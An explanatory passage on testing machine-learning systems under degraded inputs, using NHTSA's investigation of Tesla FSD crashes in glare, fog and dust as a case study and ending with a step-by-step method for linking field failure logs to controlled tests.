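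The hardest failures to test for are those that nobody thought to simulate. Fog, sun glare and airborne dust all feature in an official investigation of crashes in the United States. ImageNet-C includes fog but not the other two. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses eight simulated camera faults, including lens flare and mud on the lens but not airborne dust, and warns that they are not a complete model of real sensor failures.

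### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras to control the car while the driver supervises. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, in Rimrock, Arizona, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after a rear-end collision. CBT News reports that the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare too.

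NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and replaced it with an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). By then it had identified nine crashes. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), reports that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

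Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA's new investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it raised concerns about both the original detection system and the updated one.

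On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to warn the driver, and how many of its detections are correct (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA then moved the deadline for eight of the answers from 12 August to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). After an unrelated crash on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis. NHTSA has raised serious concerns, but in its letter it calls the problem an "alleged defect".

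#### What a simulated camera fault would have exposed

| Possible failure | Would a simulated camera fault reveal it? |
|---|---|
| FSD loses track of the car ahead | Yes, if the artificial glare or dust hides the same evidence as the real kind |
| FSD does not notice that it sees poorly | Yes, because the tester knows when the fault began and how strong it is |
| The warning comes too late | Yes, if the test continues until the car would have crashed |
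| The driver misses the warning or reacts slowly | Only if people take part |
| Poor visibility is more common than expected | No |
| The company's records miss some crashes | No |

To test whether the system detects when its vision is poor, researchers could add glare to recorded drives in small steps. They would record the glare level at which the software loses track of the car ahead and the level at which it warns the driver. The warning should come at the lower level. NHTSA has asked Tesla for all its relevant tests, so Tesla may already have done something like this.

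The warning also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react covers 75 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver needs a warning at least 139 metres away, or 4.6 seconds before impact at that speed. If fog limits the camera's view to 100 metres, the stationary car comes into view too late for the driver to stop, so the system has to react to the fog itself.

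If a system warns at every hint of glare, drivers may learn to ignore it. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its warnings are false. In a test where half the minutes have poor visibility, about 99% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. This trade-off is relevant to the Tesla case because NHTSA asked what the company had changed to reduce false detections. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

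Adding glare to finished video might also leave part of the system untested. In 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare. If this works on the sensor's raw readings, as the name suggests, a fair test would have to simulate glare in those readings or shine a bright light into a real camera.

Even a perfect simulation of the camera would leave out the driver, who is the backup when FSD fails. Sun glare can impair the camera and the driver at once, as it apparently did in Rimrock. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. Testing whether drivers notice a yellow alert without a chime requires an experiment with people.

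#### Why the crashes do not give a rate

We can infer little about the risk of using FSD in fog from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in fog with the system on. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. It has since asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't show how much the cars drive in fog with FSD on.

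Tesla's published figures have the same gap. ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that a crash is 4.1 times less likely with FSD than with manual driving, based on 100 million kilometres on public roads in the EU. Suppose people crash equally often in all conditions, and a system has a fifth of their crash rate on 99% of its kilometres but five times their rate on the other 1%. Its overall crash rate would still be about four times lower. The European figure therefore can't show whether FSD is safe in poor visibility.

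Tesla also claims a success rate above 98% in scenario tests run in rain and fog, by day and night. The report does not mention glare or dust. Estimating risk from that rate would require knowing what counted as success, how dense the fog was, and how often drivers meet such fog. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, has criticised Tesla's wider safety claims as based on weak and misleading analysis.

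### From field data to a controlled test

The photograph app can serve as an example of how to connect the two kinds of evidence:

1. Log a random sample of inputs, with the users' consent, and keep all known failures separately. Save the exact file that the model received, the question, the model version, and any retake or reworded question that followed. A log that contains only complaints can't show how common a condition is.

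2. Estimate how often each condition occurs from the random sample. At a frequency of 2%, about 2,500 inputs are needed to find 50 very dark ones. A simple brightness check can find more examples for testing, but the frequency should still come from the random sample. Count common combinations, such as dark and blurred, as conditions of their own, and repeat the count every few months to catch drift.

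3. Replay the failures, using the saved files and the same model version. If a failure disappears when the model receives the identical file again, random variation may have caused it. If it persists, try the original photograph without the app's resizing and compression, to see whether file handling was responsible.

4. Group the failures that persist by apparent cause, and count the groups with only one member. If 200 failures include 14 such groups, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly 14/200, or 7%. This rule, known as the Good–Turing estimate, only works if the 200 failures are a fair sample.

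5. Reproduce each common failure by controlled degradation. Take a clean photograph of the same scene, or of a similar one, and add the suspected fault at the strength seen in the field. If the model makes the same error, the suspected cause is plausible. If it doesn't, add the other conditions from the log one at a time, or look for something that the simulation leaves out.

6. Measure the error rate for each condition on new items and weight it by the frequencies from step 2. Then compare the result with the error rate in a random sample of real inputs, checked by people. If the test predicts 6% and users get 12%, the list of conditions is incomplete or the artificial degradations are too mild.

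7. State the claim with its limits. For the invented app, it might read: "Version 4 answers about 6.3% of questions wrongly (95% interval 4.3 to 8.3%), given the mix of photographs that users sent in June. On very dark photographs, it answers about 40% wrongly. We tested blur and darkness separately, not together, and did not count retakes. The estimate no longer holds if the model, the app's image processing or the mix of users changes."

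For a driver-assistance system, the log also has to cover the seconds before each warning and takeover, and break down the distance driven by visibility as well as by driving mode. Replaying a crash shows what the software would have detected, but testing how the car would then have braked or steered requires a simulator or a closed track.
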